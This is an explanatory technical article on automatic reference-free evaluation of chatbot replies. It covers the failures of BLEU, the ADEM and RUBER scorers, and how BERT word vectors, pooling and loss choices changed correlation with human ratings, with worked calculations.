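# Learned unreferenced dialogue evaluators: how pretrained contextual encoders changed the automatic scoring of chatbot replies

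## What is an unreferenced dialogue scorer, and why was one wanted?

An unreferenced dialogue scorer is a trained model that takes the earlier turns of a conversation and a chatbot's candidate reply, and returns a number for how good the reply is. It needs no human-written reply for comparison, so many papers call it a "reference-free metric". Researchers developed the scorers described here between 2017 and 2023 for open-domain chatbots, which converse on any subject and have no fixed task to complete. A booking system can be evaluated by whether it books the table, but a chatbot that talks about films or shopping produces only text, which someone has to judge. Researchers increasingly use large language models for this, as *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) describes.

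Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) define the task formally in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*. Let c be the context (the earlier turns), r the chatbot's reply and g a reference reply, written by a person for the same context. An automatic metric is a function f(c, r, g) that returns a score s. The metric is unreferenced if it needs only c and r to compute s.

*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) calls human evaluation the most reliable method available, but notes that the same rater can score differently depending on mood. The main problem is the delay. A developer changes a chatbot many times before finishing it, and *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) points out that waiting a few days for human ratings after every small change would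 badly slow the work. Developers wanted a score they could compute in minutes, so that they would need human raters only for the final comparison.

### One context, many good replies

For years that number was often BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation. BLEU counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a reply shares with the reference reply. For each length n it takes P_n, the fraction of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then combines the fractions:

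BLEU-N = b × exp( (1/N) × (log P_1 + … + log P_N) )

Here b is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference, and N is usually 4. Like BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR match words, though METEOR also accepts synonyms and shared word stems.

*Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how scoring a reply against a reference can go wrong. One speaker is out shopping and the other asks, "What are you shopping for?" The chatbot replies, "Some new clothes." The reference reply is "I want buy gift for my mom!" The chatbot's answer is acceptable, but its BLEU score is zero because it has no word in common with the reference. A reply invented for comparison, "I want my mom!", makes little sense, but all four of its words and two of its three word pairs occur in the reference, so its BLEU-2 score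 is about 0.39 with the standard length penalty.

Researchers call this the one-to-many problem, because one context allows many good replies and the reference is only one of them. Comparing meanings instead of shared words does not remove the problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who reports a break-in to an emergency line. The operator could ask when it happened, ask whether anyone is hurt, or promise to send someone. All of these replies are fine, but they differ in meaning as well as wording. The problem is smaller in translation, because a sentence has relatively few reasonable translations and a good one will probably resemble the reference.

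### Measuring agreement with human raters

To find out whether a metric works, researchers collect human ratings for a set of replies and compute the correlation between ratings and scores. The papers in this field nearly all report two coefficients, Pearson's and Spearman's. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship of the kind they measure. Take five invented replies:

| Reply | Human rating | Metric's score | Rank by rating | Rank by score |
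|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 1.00 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The average rating is 3 and the average score is 0.40. The calculation multiplies each reply's distance from the average rating by its distance from the average score, which gives 0.60, 0.10, 0, 0 and 1.20. These products sum to 1.90. The squared distances sum to 10 for the ratings and 0.50 for the scores, so the correlation is 1.90 / √(10 × 0.50), or about 0.85.

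Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores. B and C each differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences sum to 2. With no ties, the formula for n replies is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. If reply E scored 0.50 instead of 1.00, the ranking and the Spearman correlation would stay the same, but the Pearson correlation would rise to 0.90 because the points would lie closer to a straight line.

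The calculation above is at turn level, where each data point is one reply. At system level, each data point is one chatbot, with its ratings and scores averaged across its replies. System-level figures tend to be much higher because errors on single replies partly cancel in the average. They also rest on far fewer data points, since a study of four chatbots has only four, however many replies it includes.

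### The evidence against word overlap

Liu, Lowe and colleagues ran the survey that turned many researchers against BLEU for dialogue, published in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016). They took 20 contexts from casual Twitter exchanges and 20 from technical-support chats in the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, with five replies to each context. One reply was a random utterance from elsewhere in the data, one came from a person, and three came from chatbots of the period (two that retrieved stored replies and one neural network that generated its own). Twenty-five computer science volunteers rated every reply for appropriateness from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest.

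The survey also covered embedding measures, which use word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for word meanings. The simplest averages the vectors of all the words in the reply, does the same for the reference, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two averages. These were the turn-level correlations:

| Measure | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
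|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |

No measure correlated significantly with the ratings on Ubuntu. The raters were consistent with one another. When Liu and colleagues split them at random into two groups, the groups' ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 on both datasets.

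One Twitter exchange shows how the embedding measures could misjudge a reply. A user says they have never felt sadder and hints at a long story. The reference reply offers to listen and says "youre welcome", while the candidate reply says "i 'm just so happy for you". People rated the candidate badly, but the embedding measures rated it well. Liu and colleagues think this is most likely because "happy" and "welcome" have similar vectors. None of these measures takes the context as input, so none could account for the user's sadness.

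Even the 0.36 for BLEU-2 on Twitter was inflated. Each utterance in the data still began with a marker showing who was speaking, and BLEU had counted matching markers as matching words. When Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) removed the markers in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, BLEU-2's correlation fell to 0.07, and none of the word-overlap measures they retested kept a significant correlation.

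*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) objects that turn-level correlation is an unfair test, because BLEU does poorly on single sentences even in translation. It argues that the Spearman correlation for dialogue rises from 0.1 to nearly 0.5 when the unit is a set of 100 replies. The objection is reasonable, since a developer choosing between two chatbots cares about averages. Lowe and colleagues found system-level Pearson correlations of 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4, but they had only four sources of replies and neither figure differs significantly from zero, so these results do little to settle the matter. The objection still doesn't justify using BLEU to identify which individual replies are bad.

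Another way to improve the old measures is to collect more references. Gupta and colleagues paid crowd workers to write four extra replies for each of 6,740 contexts in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and scored each chatbot reply against whichever reference it matched best. On a sample of 100 contexts, BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.21. But the workers had to write nearly 27,000 replies, and five references still cover only a few of the things a person might sensibly say.

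### ADEM: learning from human ratings

Liu and colleagues had suggested that a model might learn to score replies from data. Lowe and colleagues built one and named it ADEM, for automatic dialogue evaluation model. They collected 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter contexts, with one human rating from 1 to 5 for each reply, and trained the model on 2,872 of them.

ADEM uses a recurrent neural network, which processes words in order, to turn the context, the reference reply and the chatbot's reply into three vectors, **c**, **g** and **r**. The score is

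score = (**c**ᵀM**r** + **g**ᵀN**r** − α) / β

M and N are matrices learned in training, and α and β are constants that bring the initial scores into the 1-to-5 range. The first term is large when the reply fits the context, and the second is large when the reply resembles the reference. Training minimises the squared difference between the score and the human rating. The recurrent network was trained beforehand to predict the next turn in unrated conversations, so the human ratings were used to fit only the two matrices.

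On 616 held-out replies, ADEM reached a turn-level Pearson correlation of 0.436, against 0.120 for BLEU-2. Its system-level correlation was 0.954, though again over only four sources. Lowe and colleagues also trained reduced versions of the model. One that compared the reply only with the context reached 0.363, and one that compared it only with the reference reached 0.360. The context was therefore about as useful as the reference, which is encouraging for scoring without references, but the full model still needed a reference for every reply.

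It also needed the ratings, and training on them generalized poorly to new sources of replies. When Lowe and colleagues left one source out of training and then tested on it, the Pearson correlation averaged 0.13, and for one of the retrieval chatbots it was 0.03. Such a model is meant to score new chatbots, so this is a serious weakness, more serious than Lowe and colleagues acknowledged.

In 2019, ADEM's first author, Ryan Lowe, wrote about the paper for ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers reassess their own work. Lowe disclosed that the paper had left out an experiment in which ADEM's scores showed no correlation with the ratings from the 2016 Twitter survey. Lowe blamed the small dataset and its bias towards short human replies, and knew of nobody who had used ADEM to evaluate a chatbot. By then, other researchers had also fooled ADEM with small changes to the text. In The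 Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, Lowe recalled telling colleagues that ADEM was "a cool idea" but not yet fit for use.

### Training without ratings, and the choice of word vectors

Yeh and colleagues argue against training on human ratings because they are expensive and a model trained on them may fit too closely to the topics and chatbots in the sample. The usual alternative is negative sampling, which pairs each context from real conversations with its true reply as a good example and with a reply from elsewhere as a bad one. This costs almost nothing and needs no raters. The unreferenced part of RUBER, a scorer from 2017, was trained this way.

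RUBER took static word vectors as input, of the kind that the program word2vec produces. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, derived from the words that tend to occur near it in a large body of text. "Play" therefore has the same vector in "The shortstop made a spectacular play" and "She signed to do a Broadway play." *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) lists the words closest to "play" in a set of static vectors called GloVe. They include "game", "players" and "football", and the theatrical sense is almost absent. A scorer can add a network that processes the static vectors in order, but that network has to learn how context changes meaning from the scorer's own, much smaller, training data.

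A contextual encoder is a pretrained network that computes a new vector for each word from the text around it. Peters and colleagues repeated the search with their encoder, ELMo, using a baseball sentence and a Broadway sentence much like the two above. For the baseball sentence, the nearest use of "play" was in a sentence praising a young player's hitting, and for the Broadway sentence, it was in one about actors in a successful stage production.

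Most later scorers adopted BERT, an encoder that Google released in the same year. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces at random, masked most of those, and trained the network to recover all the selected pieces from the text on both sides. They also gave it pairs of passages, half of them consecutive and half with a random second passage, and trained it to tell which was which. This second task, next-sentence prediction, is very similar to negative sampling for dialogue, with prose passages in place of contexts and replies.

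## How did RUBER score a reply with static word vectors?

*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017), short for "Referenced metric and Unreferenced metric Blended Evaluation Routine", combined two scorers. The unreferenced scorer compares a reply with the query, the single turn before it, and the referenced scorer compares it with a reference reply.

The 2017 paper was a short preprint. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2018) published a version at the AAAI conference, also titled *RUBER*, with the same main results. It also reports several settings, the number of rated samples and a test on a second forum. Tao and colleagues also explain there why the query should help. They sorted human-written replies into five groups by their human ratings and found that the better-rated replies were more similar to their queries, so a reply's relation to its query carries some information about its quality.

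### From word vectors to a score

The unreferenced half starts by looking up a static vector for each word in the query and the reply. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network, processes the vectors in order and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. If x_t is the vector of word t and h_{t−1} is the state before it, the update is

g_t = σ(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g)

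u_t = σ(W_u x_t + U_u h_{t−1} + b_u)

h̃_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h(g_t ∘ h_{t−1}) + b_h)

h_t = (1 − u_t) ∘ h_{t−1} + u_t ∘ h̃_t

The W, U and b terms are learned weights, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The gate g_t controls how much of the old state goes into the proposed new state h̃_t, and u_t controls how much of the proposal replaces the old state. If an entry of u_t is 0.1, for example, the network keeps 90% of the old value.

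A second GRU runs from the last word to the first. RUBER joins the final states of the two GRUs into one vector per sentence, **q** for the query and **r** for the reply. The word vectors are static, so only the GRUs can take account of a word's neighbours.

The next step joins **q**, **r** and the single number **q**ᵀM**r** into one long vector. M is a learned matrix, as in ADEM. *Modeling Relational Information in Question-Answer Pairs with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Severyn and Moschitti, 2016) used the same term to rank answers to questions, and describes M as transforming the answer's vector so that it lies close to the question's. This is useful because a question and a fitting answer can have different features. For example, suppose each vector has two numbers: the first is 1 when a sentence asks about a place, and the second is 1 when it names a place. The question "Where are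 you?" is (1, 0) and the answer "In Beijing" is (0, 1), so their ordinary dot product is 0, as if they were unrelated. If M has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, **q**ᵀM**r** is 1.

Finally, a small network with one hidden layer turns the long vector into the score s(q, r). Its last step is a sigmoid, the function σ above, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

### The ranking loss

For each real pair of query q and reply r, Tao and colleagues drew a negative reply r⁻ at random from the training set. They trained the network to minimise

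J = max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻))

Δ is the margin by which the true reply should outscore the negative one. The preprint gives no value for it, but the AAAI version sets it to 0.05, a value chosen on validation data.

Suppose the half-trained network gives the true reply "Some new clothes" a score of 0.80 for the query "What are you shopping for?" An easy negative, such as "The match went to extra time", might score 0.20. Then 0.05 − 0.80 + 0.20 = −0.55, so J is 0 and the pair doesn't change the network. A harder negative is "The shop closes at six", which is on topic but doesn't answer the question. If it scores 0.78, J is 0.05 − 0.80 + 0.78 = 0.03. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the true reply's score and lower the negative's until they are 0.05 apart.

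Most randomly drawn replies are about a different subject, so hard negatives turn up only by chance. Other researchers were already looking for them deliberately. *Attentive Pooling Networks* (2016) used the same form of loss to rank answers, but drew 50 wrong answers for each question and trained only on the highest-scoring one.

The loss also doesn't require scores to be comparable across queries, because it only compares two replies to the same query. A network that gives 0.30 to the true reply and 0.20 to the negative for one query, and 0.90 and 0.80 for another, has a loss of zero on both. This matters for evaluation because a turn-level correlation compares scores across queries. Any consistency across queries has to come from the network using the same weights for all of them.

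### The referenced half and the blend

The referenced half has no network to train. For each position in the word vectors, it takes the largest value among the words of a sentence (max pooling) and the smallest (min pooling), then joins the two lists end to end to form a sentence vector. If a reference reply has two words with vectors (0.2, −0.5) and (0.6, 0.1), the maxima are (0.6, 0.1) and the minima are (0.2, −0.5), so its sentence vector is (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, −0.5). A chatbot's reply with word vectors (0.5, −0.4) and (0.1, 0.3) has the sentence vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.4). The score is the cosine of the angle between the two sentence vectors, about 0.95 in this example. The real word vectors had 50 numbers each and were trained with word2vec on the forum data.

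Tao and colleagues kept both extremes because the sign of a number in a word vector is arbitrary, so a large negative value may matter as much as a large positive one. In the preprint, they add that pooling gives more weight to uncommon words, since training pulls the vectors of very common words towards zero. They dropped this remark from the AAAI version. Pooling also discards word order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" get identical vectors and a cosine of 1.

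To put the two halves on the same scale, RUBER subtracts the lowest value of each score and divides by the range, so that both run from 0 to 1. It then blends them in one of four ways. For a reply with an unreferenced score of 0.9 and a referenced score of 0.4, these give:

| Blend | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.4) | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.65 |

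In one of the paper's examples, each half of RUBER offsets the other's lower score. The query is "It seems very near" and the reference reply is "Where are you?" One chatbot answered "I also think it's near" and the other "Where are you from?" Raters gave both replies 1.78 out of 2. On the same scale, the unreferenced half gave the first reply 1.89 and the second only 1.15, while the referenced half gave them 1.53 and 1.78. The averages, 1.71 and 1.47, are both reasonable. BLEU-2 was zero for both replies.

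### The experiment

Tao and colleagues trained RUBER on 1,449,218 query-reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese online forum. They tested it on two chatbots, a retrieval system and a sequence-to-sequence network, which encodes the query as vectors and generates a new reply word by word. Nine volunteers rated replies from 300 randomly selected samples as 0 (bad), 1 (borderline) or 2 (good).

These chatbots were weak. In *Two are Better than One*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2016) had built the retrieval system and rated both it and a sequence-to-sequence model on the same scale. The retrieval system averaged 0.996 and the sequence-to-sequence model 0.907, so a typical reply was borderline. The sequence-to-sequence model, for example, replied "I'm sorry" when asked to recommend health products for a pregnant woman.

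The correlations with human ratings were as follows. BLEU-2 here counts only matching word pairs, without the single words that the usual version includes.

| Measure | Retrieval, Pearson | Retrieval, Spearman | Seq-to-seq, Pearson | Seq-to-seq, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Referenced half | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
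| Cosine of query and reply, untrained | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Unreferenced half | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Blend, minimum | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Blend, geometric mean | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Blend, arithmetic mean | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Blend, maximum | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Two raters, average over pairs | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Two raters, best pair | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

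RUBER's agreement with human ratings came mostly from its unreferenced half, which beat every measure that used only the reference reply, although it used neither human ratings nor a reference. Taking the maximum of the two halves' scores was the only blend that worked poorly, since a reply then needs a high score from only one half. The other blends added 0.02 to 0.04 to the Pearson correlation. Tao and colleagues call the improvement over the single halves significant, but the p-values in their table only test whether each correlation differs from zero. With 300 replies, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.43 runs from about 0.33 to 0.52, so a gain this small could be partly due to chance.

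The untrained cosine is the most surprising result in the table. For the sequence-to-sequence chatbot, pooling the word vectors of the query and reply and comparing them gave a correlation of 0.38, and the trained network improved on that by only 0.03. For the retrieval system, the network nearly doubled the correlation, from 0.23 to 0.43. A likely reason is that the retrieval system already chose its replies partly by word overlap and vector similarity, as Song and colleagues describe. Most of its replies would therefore resemble the query, so similarity would do little to separate good replies from bad ones.

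The AAAI version also tests RUBER on Baidu Tieba, another Chinese forum, without retraining. Nine volunteers rated 150 replies from a sequence-to-sequence chatbot. The unreferenced half's Pearson correlation with their ratings was 0.29, down from 0.41 on Douban and barely above the referenced half's 0.27. The correlation for the geometric mean of the two scores fell less, to 0.39. Tao and colleagues call the loss slight, which is fair for the blend but understates the drop for the unreferenced half. These results support blending more strongly than the Douban results do.

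### How close was RUBER to human agreement?

Tao and colleagues compare two different measures when they conclude that RUBER has "near-human correlation". Their reason is that RUBER's 0.46 and 0.45 are close to the 0.49 and 0.47 between raters. Each human figure is the average correlation between pairs of individual raters, whose scores are noisy. The paper plots RUBER's scores against the average of all nine raters, and the table presumably uses that average too. Averaging cancels much of the noise, which makes RUBER's target easier to predict.

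A standard model of rating noise shows how much this matters. Suppose that every rating is the reply's true quality plus an error that is independent from rater to rater. If two raters correlate at ρ, a single rating correlates with true quality at √ρ, and the average of k ratings does so at

√( kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

For the retrieval system, ρ is 0.49, so a single rater correlates with true quality at 0.70, the average of eight raters at 0.94 and the average of nine at 0.95. Under this model, the correlation between two measurements is the product of their correlations with true quality. One rater should therefore correlate with the average of the other eight at about 0.70 × 0.94, or 0.66, compared with RUBER's 0.46. For the sequence-to-sequence chatbot, the same calculation gives 0.64, compared with RUBER's 0.45.

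RUBER's correlation can also be converted to the one expected with a single rater. Dividing its 0.46 by 0.95 and multiplying by 0.70 gives about 0.34, while the correlation between two human raters was 0.49. RUBER was clearly worse than one volunteer in both comparisons.

Real ratings fit the model well. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) examined five crowd workers' ratings of 1,600 news summaries. On coherence, single raters correlated with one another at 0.49, much like RUBER's volunteers. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.63 between one worker and the average of the other four, and the measured value was 0.627. But the model treats whatever the raters have in common as true quality, and the data show the limits of this assumption. Three experts rated the same summaries, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the crowd's,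 although both panels were internally consistent. RUBER's nine volunteers were also only one panel, and another might have ranked the replies differently.

A perfect scorer would reach a correlation of only 0.95 with the average of RUBER's nine raters, because that average still contains some noise. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) derives this ceiling for datasets where some items have more ratings or more disagreement than others. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent panels of the same kind. When Cumlin split the raters of a speech-quality dataset into two groups, the predicted correlation was 0.798 and the measured correlation was 0.801.

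Noisy ratings can also make a scorer look better than it is. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model label whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset with five human labels per item. Overall, the model agreed with the human majority slightly more than people agreed with one another, at 0.72 against 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On the items where all five people gave the same label, human agreement was 1 by definition, but the model reached only 0.83. It seemed to match people overall only because of the items on which they disagreed. Tao and colleagues did not separate replies by how much the raters agreed, so the published table doesn't show how RUBER did on the clear cases.

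Researchers now have fairer tests for claims of human-level scoring. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the model or that rater agrees better with the other raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets where different people rated different items. With its default prompting, language models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations.

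## What changed when BERT replaced static word vectors?

At a workshop in June 2019, Ghazarian and colleagues presented a version of RUBER that took its word vectors from BERT. As in the original, a network learns from random negatives to score how well a reply fits its query. They varied the word vectors, the method of combining them into a sentence vector, and the loss. They tested every combination, so their results show how far BERT's advantage depended on the other two choices.

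### The three choices

The static vectors had 300 numbers each and came from word2vec, trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. The contextual vectors had 768 numbers each and came from the smaller "base" version of BERT. The two sets differ in size, training text, and whether they depend on context. BERT's own input layer would have made a cleaner comparison, since its vectors are the same size as the contextual ones but don't yet reflect the surrounding words. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) uses that layer as a baseline for this reason.

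The scorer encodes the query and the reply separately, so a word's BERT vector reflects only the sentence it appears in. In the reply "It was a great play", the word "play" gets the same vector whether the query was about a baseball game or a night at the theatre. The rest of the network then has to determine whether the reply fits the query.

BERT can also process two sentences together, as it does in next-sentence prediction. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, compared this with encoding each text separately on another task, rating how similar two arguments are. On topics the training data covered, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.75 when BERT processed both arguments together and 0.74 when it encoded them separately. On a new topic, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.51.

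Ghazarian and colleagues tried three ways of making the sentence vector. The first was a two-layer version of RUBER's recurrent network. The second was max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each position, whereas RUBER's referenced half also keeps the smallest. The third was mean pooling, which averages the values in each position. Neither kind of pooling has any weights to train.

They also compared RUBER's ranking loss with cross-entropy loss, which treats scoring as a classification task. The network outputs a probability p that a reply is the true one, and training minimises

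J = −log p(q, r) − log(1 − p(q, r⁻))

where r is the true reply to query q and r⁻ is a negative. When the true reply scores 0.80 and the negative 0.78, RUBER's ranking loss is only 0.03. The cross-entropy loss is 0.22 + 1.51 = 1.73, nearly all of it from the negative, and it keeps pushing the negative towards 0 and the true reply towards 1.

Replacing the ranking loss with cross-entropy should, in principle, help with evaluation. Turn-level correlation needs scores that are comparable across queries. The ranking loss doesn't require this, but cross-entropy encourages it by pushing the scores of all true replies towards the same value.

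The experiment compares twelve scorers, which combine two kinds of word vector, three kinds of sentence vector and two losses. The paper calls this a "2x2x2 factorial design", but it reports max and mean pooling separately.

### Data and ratings

Ghazarian and colleagues used 20,000 query-reply pairs from DailyDialog to train a sequence-to-sequence chatbot and a separate 22,000 to train the scorers. They set the chatbot's sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.01, so it nearly always picked the most probable next word.

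Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 300 of the chatbot's replies for appropriateness, from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each reply, and 106 took part in total. To "Can I try this one on?", the chatbot replied "Yes, of course", and all three workers rated the reply 5. When a hotel porter asked "May I help you?", it replied "No, it was nothing to leave", which the workers rated 1, 2 and 1.

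Each reply had only three ratings, and *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten are too few for many common metrics. The paper that compared the twelve scorers doesn't report how well its workers agreed, so readers can't estimate the highest correlation a scorer could have reached. But all twelve were compared against the same noisy ratings, so the noise doesn't favour BERT.

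### The twelve results

The first row is the unreferenced half of RUBER in its original design.

| Word vectors | Sentence vector | Loss | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Recurrent network | Ranking | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| word2vec | Recurrent network | Cross-entropy | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| word2vec | Max pooling | Ranking | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| word2vec | Max pooling | Cross-entropy | 0.25 | 0.25 |
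| word2vec | Mean pooling | Ranking | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| word2vec | Mean pooling | Cross-entropy | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BERT | Recurrent network | Ranking | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| BERT | Recurrent network | Cross-entropy | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| BERT | Max pooling | Ranking | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| BERT | Max pooling | Cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| BERT | Mean pooling | Ranking | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| BERT | Mean pooling | Cross-entropy | 0.32 | 0.29 |

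The paper also reports that the cosine similarity between the scorers' outputs and the human ratings rose from 0.56 for RUBER's design to 0.70 for the best scorer. This measure is hard to interpret, because an uninformative scorer that gave every reply the same score would have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the ratings 1, 2 and 3.

Replacing word2vec with BERT and keeping the rest of RUBER's design raised the Pearson correlation from 0.28 to 0.38, but the Spearman correlation only from 0.30 to 0.31. The scores therefore came closer to a straight-line relationship with the ratings, but their ranking of the replies hardly improved. With the recurrent network and cross-entropy, the Spearman correlation fell slightly. It rose clearly only with pooling, by 0.09 to 0.23. Three of the six BERT scorers ranked the replies less accurately than RUBER's original design with word2vec.

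Three changes separate RUBER's design from the best scorer: BERT in place of word2vec, max pooling, and cross-entropy loss. The gain from each depends on the order in which they are made, and BERT helps more after the other two changes than before them. If BERT comes first, it adds 0.10 to the Pearson correlation, after which max pooling adds 0.03 and cross-entropy 0.14. If BERT comes last, it adds 0.30, because word2vec with the other two changes reached only 0.25. Averaged over the six possible orders, BERT is the most important change, contributing 0.18 of the total gain of 0.27, compared with 0.07 for max pooling and 0.02 for cross-entropy.

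Ghazarian and colleagues observe that the ranking loss generally worked better with word2vec, while the best BERT scorer used cross-entropy, and they leave the reason to future research. The table shows a simpler pattern, in which cross-entropy gave a higher Pearson correlation than the ranking loss with max pooling, for either type of vector, and a lower one in the other four comparisons. So the expected benefit of comparable scores appeared only with max pooling.

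The baseline was also weaker than in the original RUBER study, where Tao and colleagues measured a Pearson correlation of 0.41 for the same design on a sequence-to-sequence chatbot. The two figures aren't directly comparable, which is a common problem in this field. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes that researchers validate metrics on different datasets, with different correlation measures and human judgments of differing quality. Here, the amount of training data probably matters a good deal, because the original RUBER had about 66 times as many training pairs. BERT is already pretrained, so a small dialogue dataset should hurt it less than a recurrent network trained from scratch. Some of its advantage might disappear with 1.4 million pairs, which this experiment didn't test.

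### Why did pooling suit BERT?

Ghazarian and colleagues argue that BERT's vectors already contain information about each word's context, so a recurrent network on top would add parameters "with no real gains". Ethayarajh provides good evidence for the first claim, finding that on average a single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's BERT vectors. Even the vectors for words such as "the" and "of" depend heavily on the sentence. Pooled BERT vectors can therefore keep some information about how the words fit together, unlike pooled word2vec vectors, which are the same whatever the word order.

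The point about parameters is weaker. With BERT's vectors as input, a recurrent network of the size used has roughly 985,000 weights. But replacing it with pooling lengthens each sentence vector from 256 numbers to 768, so the later parts of the scorer have to grow. If the scorer kept RUBER's matrix M and used one recurrent network for both sentences, pooling would reduce the number of weights up to the first layer of the final network only from about 1.2 million to 1.0 million.

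With BERT, only max pooling worked better than the recurrent network, although the paper concludes that pooling in general did. The two max-pooling scorers had an average Pearson correlation of 0.48. Mean pooling averaged 0.33, about the same as the recurrent network.

Max pooling's success is surprising, because mean pooling usually does better with BERT. *Universal Text Representation from BERT* (2019) found mean pooling the best method in every category of task it covered. When Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT to match human ratings of sentence similarity, mean pooling reached a correlation of 0.87 and max pooling only 0.70. The gap was much smaller, 0.81 against 0.79, when they trained BERT as a classifier. Max pooling may have suited this dataset, or its advantage may be partly due to chance.

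One possible explanation is that max pooling lets a few important words determine the sentence vector, while mean pooling gives every word equal weight, as Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Baseline Needs More Love*. A few words are often enough to show that a reply is off topic. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, their max-pooled static vectors reached 83.8% accuracy, against 82.3% for mean pooling and 80.6% for a recurrent network.

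That result also shows that static vectors don't always need a recurrent network. However, Shen and colleagues had 549,000 training pairs for the task, and they found pooling less effective on short sentences, where word order matters more. Most turns in everyday conversation are short. In the dialogue experiment, word2vec clearly benefited from the recurrent network under the ranking loss, but under cross-entropy loss, max pooling scored slightly higher than the recurrent network, at 0.25 against 0.22.

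### Adding a reference made the scores worse

Ghazarian and colleagues also built full blended scorers by adding RUBER's comparison with a reference reply. They did this for the original design, with word2vec in both halves, and for their best design, with BERT in both. The Pearson correlations were:

| Design | Unreferenced half alone | Blend, minimum | Blend, maximum | Blend, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
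| Original, word2vec | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Best, BERT | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Every blend of the referenced and unreferenced scores did worse than the unreferenced score alone, including on Spearman correlation. Tao and colleagues had found that most blends helped and that the maximum was the worst blend, but here the minimum was by far the worst. This would happen if the referenced score was usually the lower of the two and was only weakly related to the ratings, since the minimum would then mostly be the referenced score.

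A short calculation shows how poor the referenced half probably was. Suppose the two halves have the same spread and are uncorrelated with each other. If their correlations with the ratings are r₁ and r₂, the correlation of their mean is

(r₁ + r₂) / √2

For the original design, the mean of the two halves had a correlation of 0.22, so the halves' separate correlations sum to about 0.31, and the referenced half's is about 0.03. The same calculation gives 0.09 for the referenced half of the BERT design. These estimates are rough because the halves may not be independent, but both are far below the referenced half's correlations of 0.28 and 0.34 in the original RUBER study.

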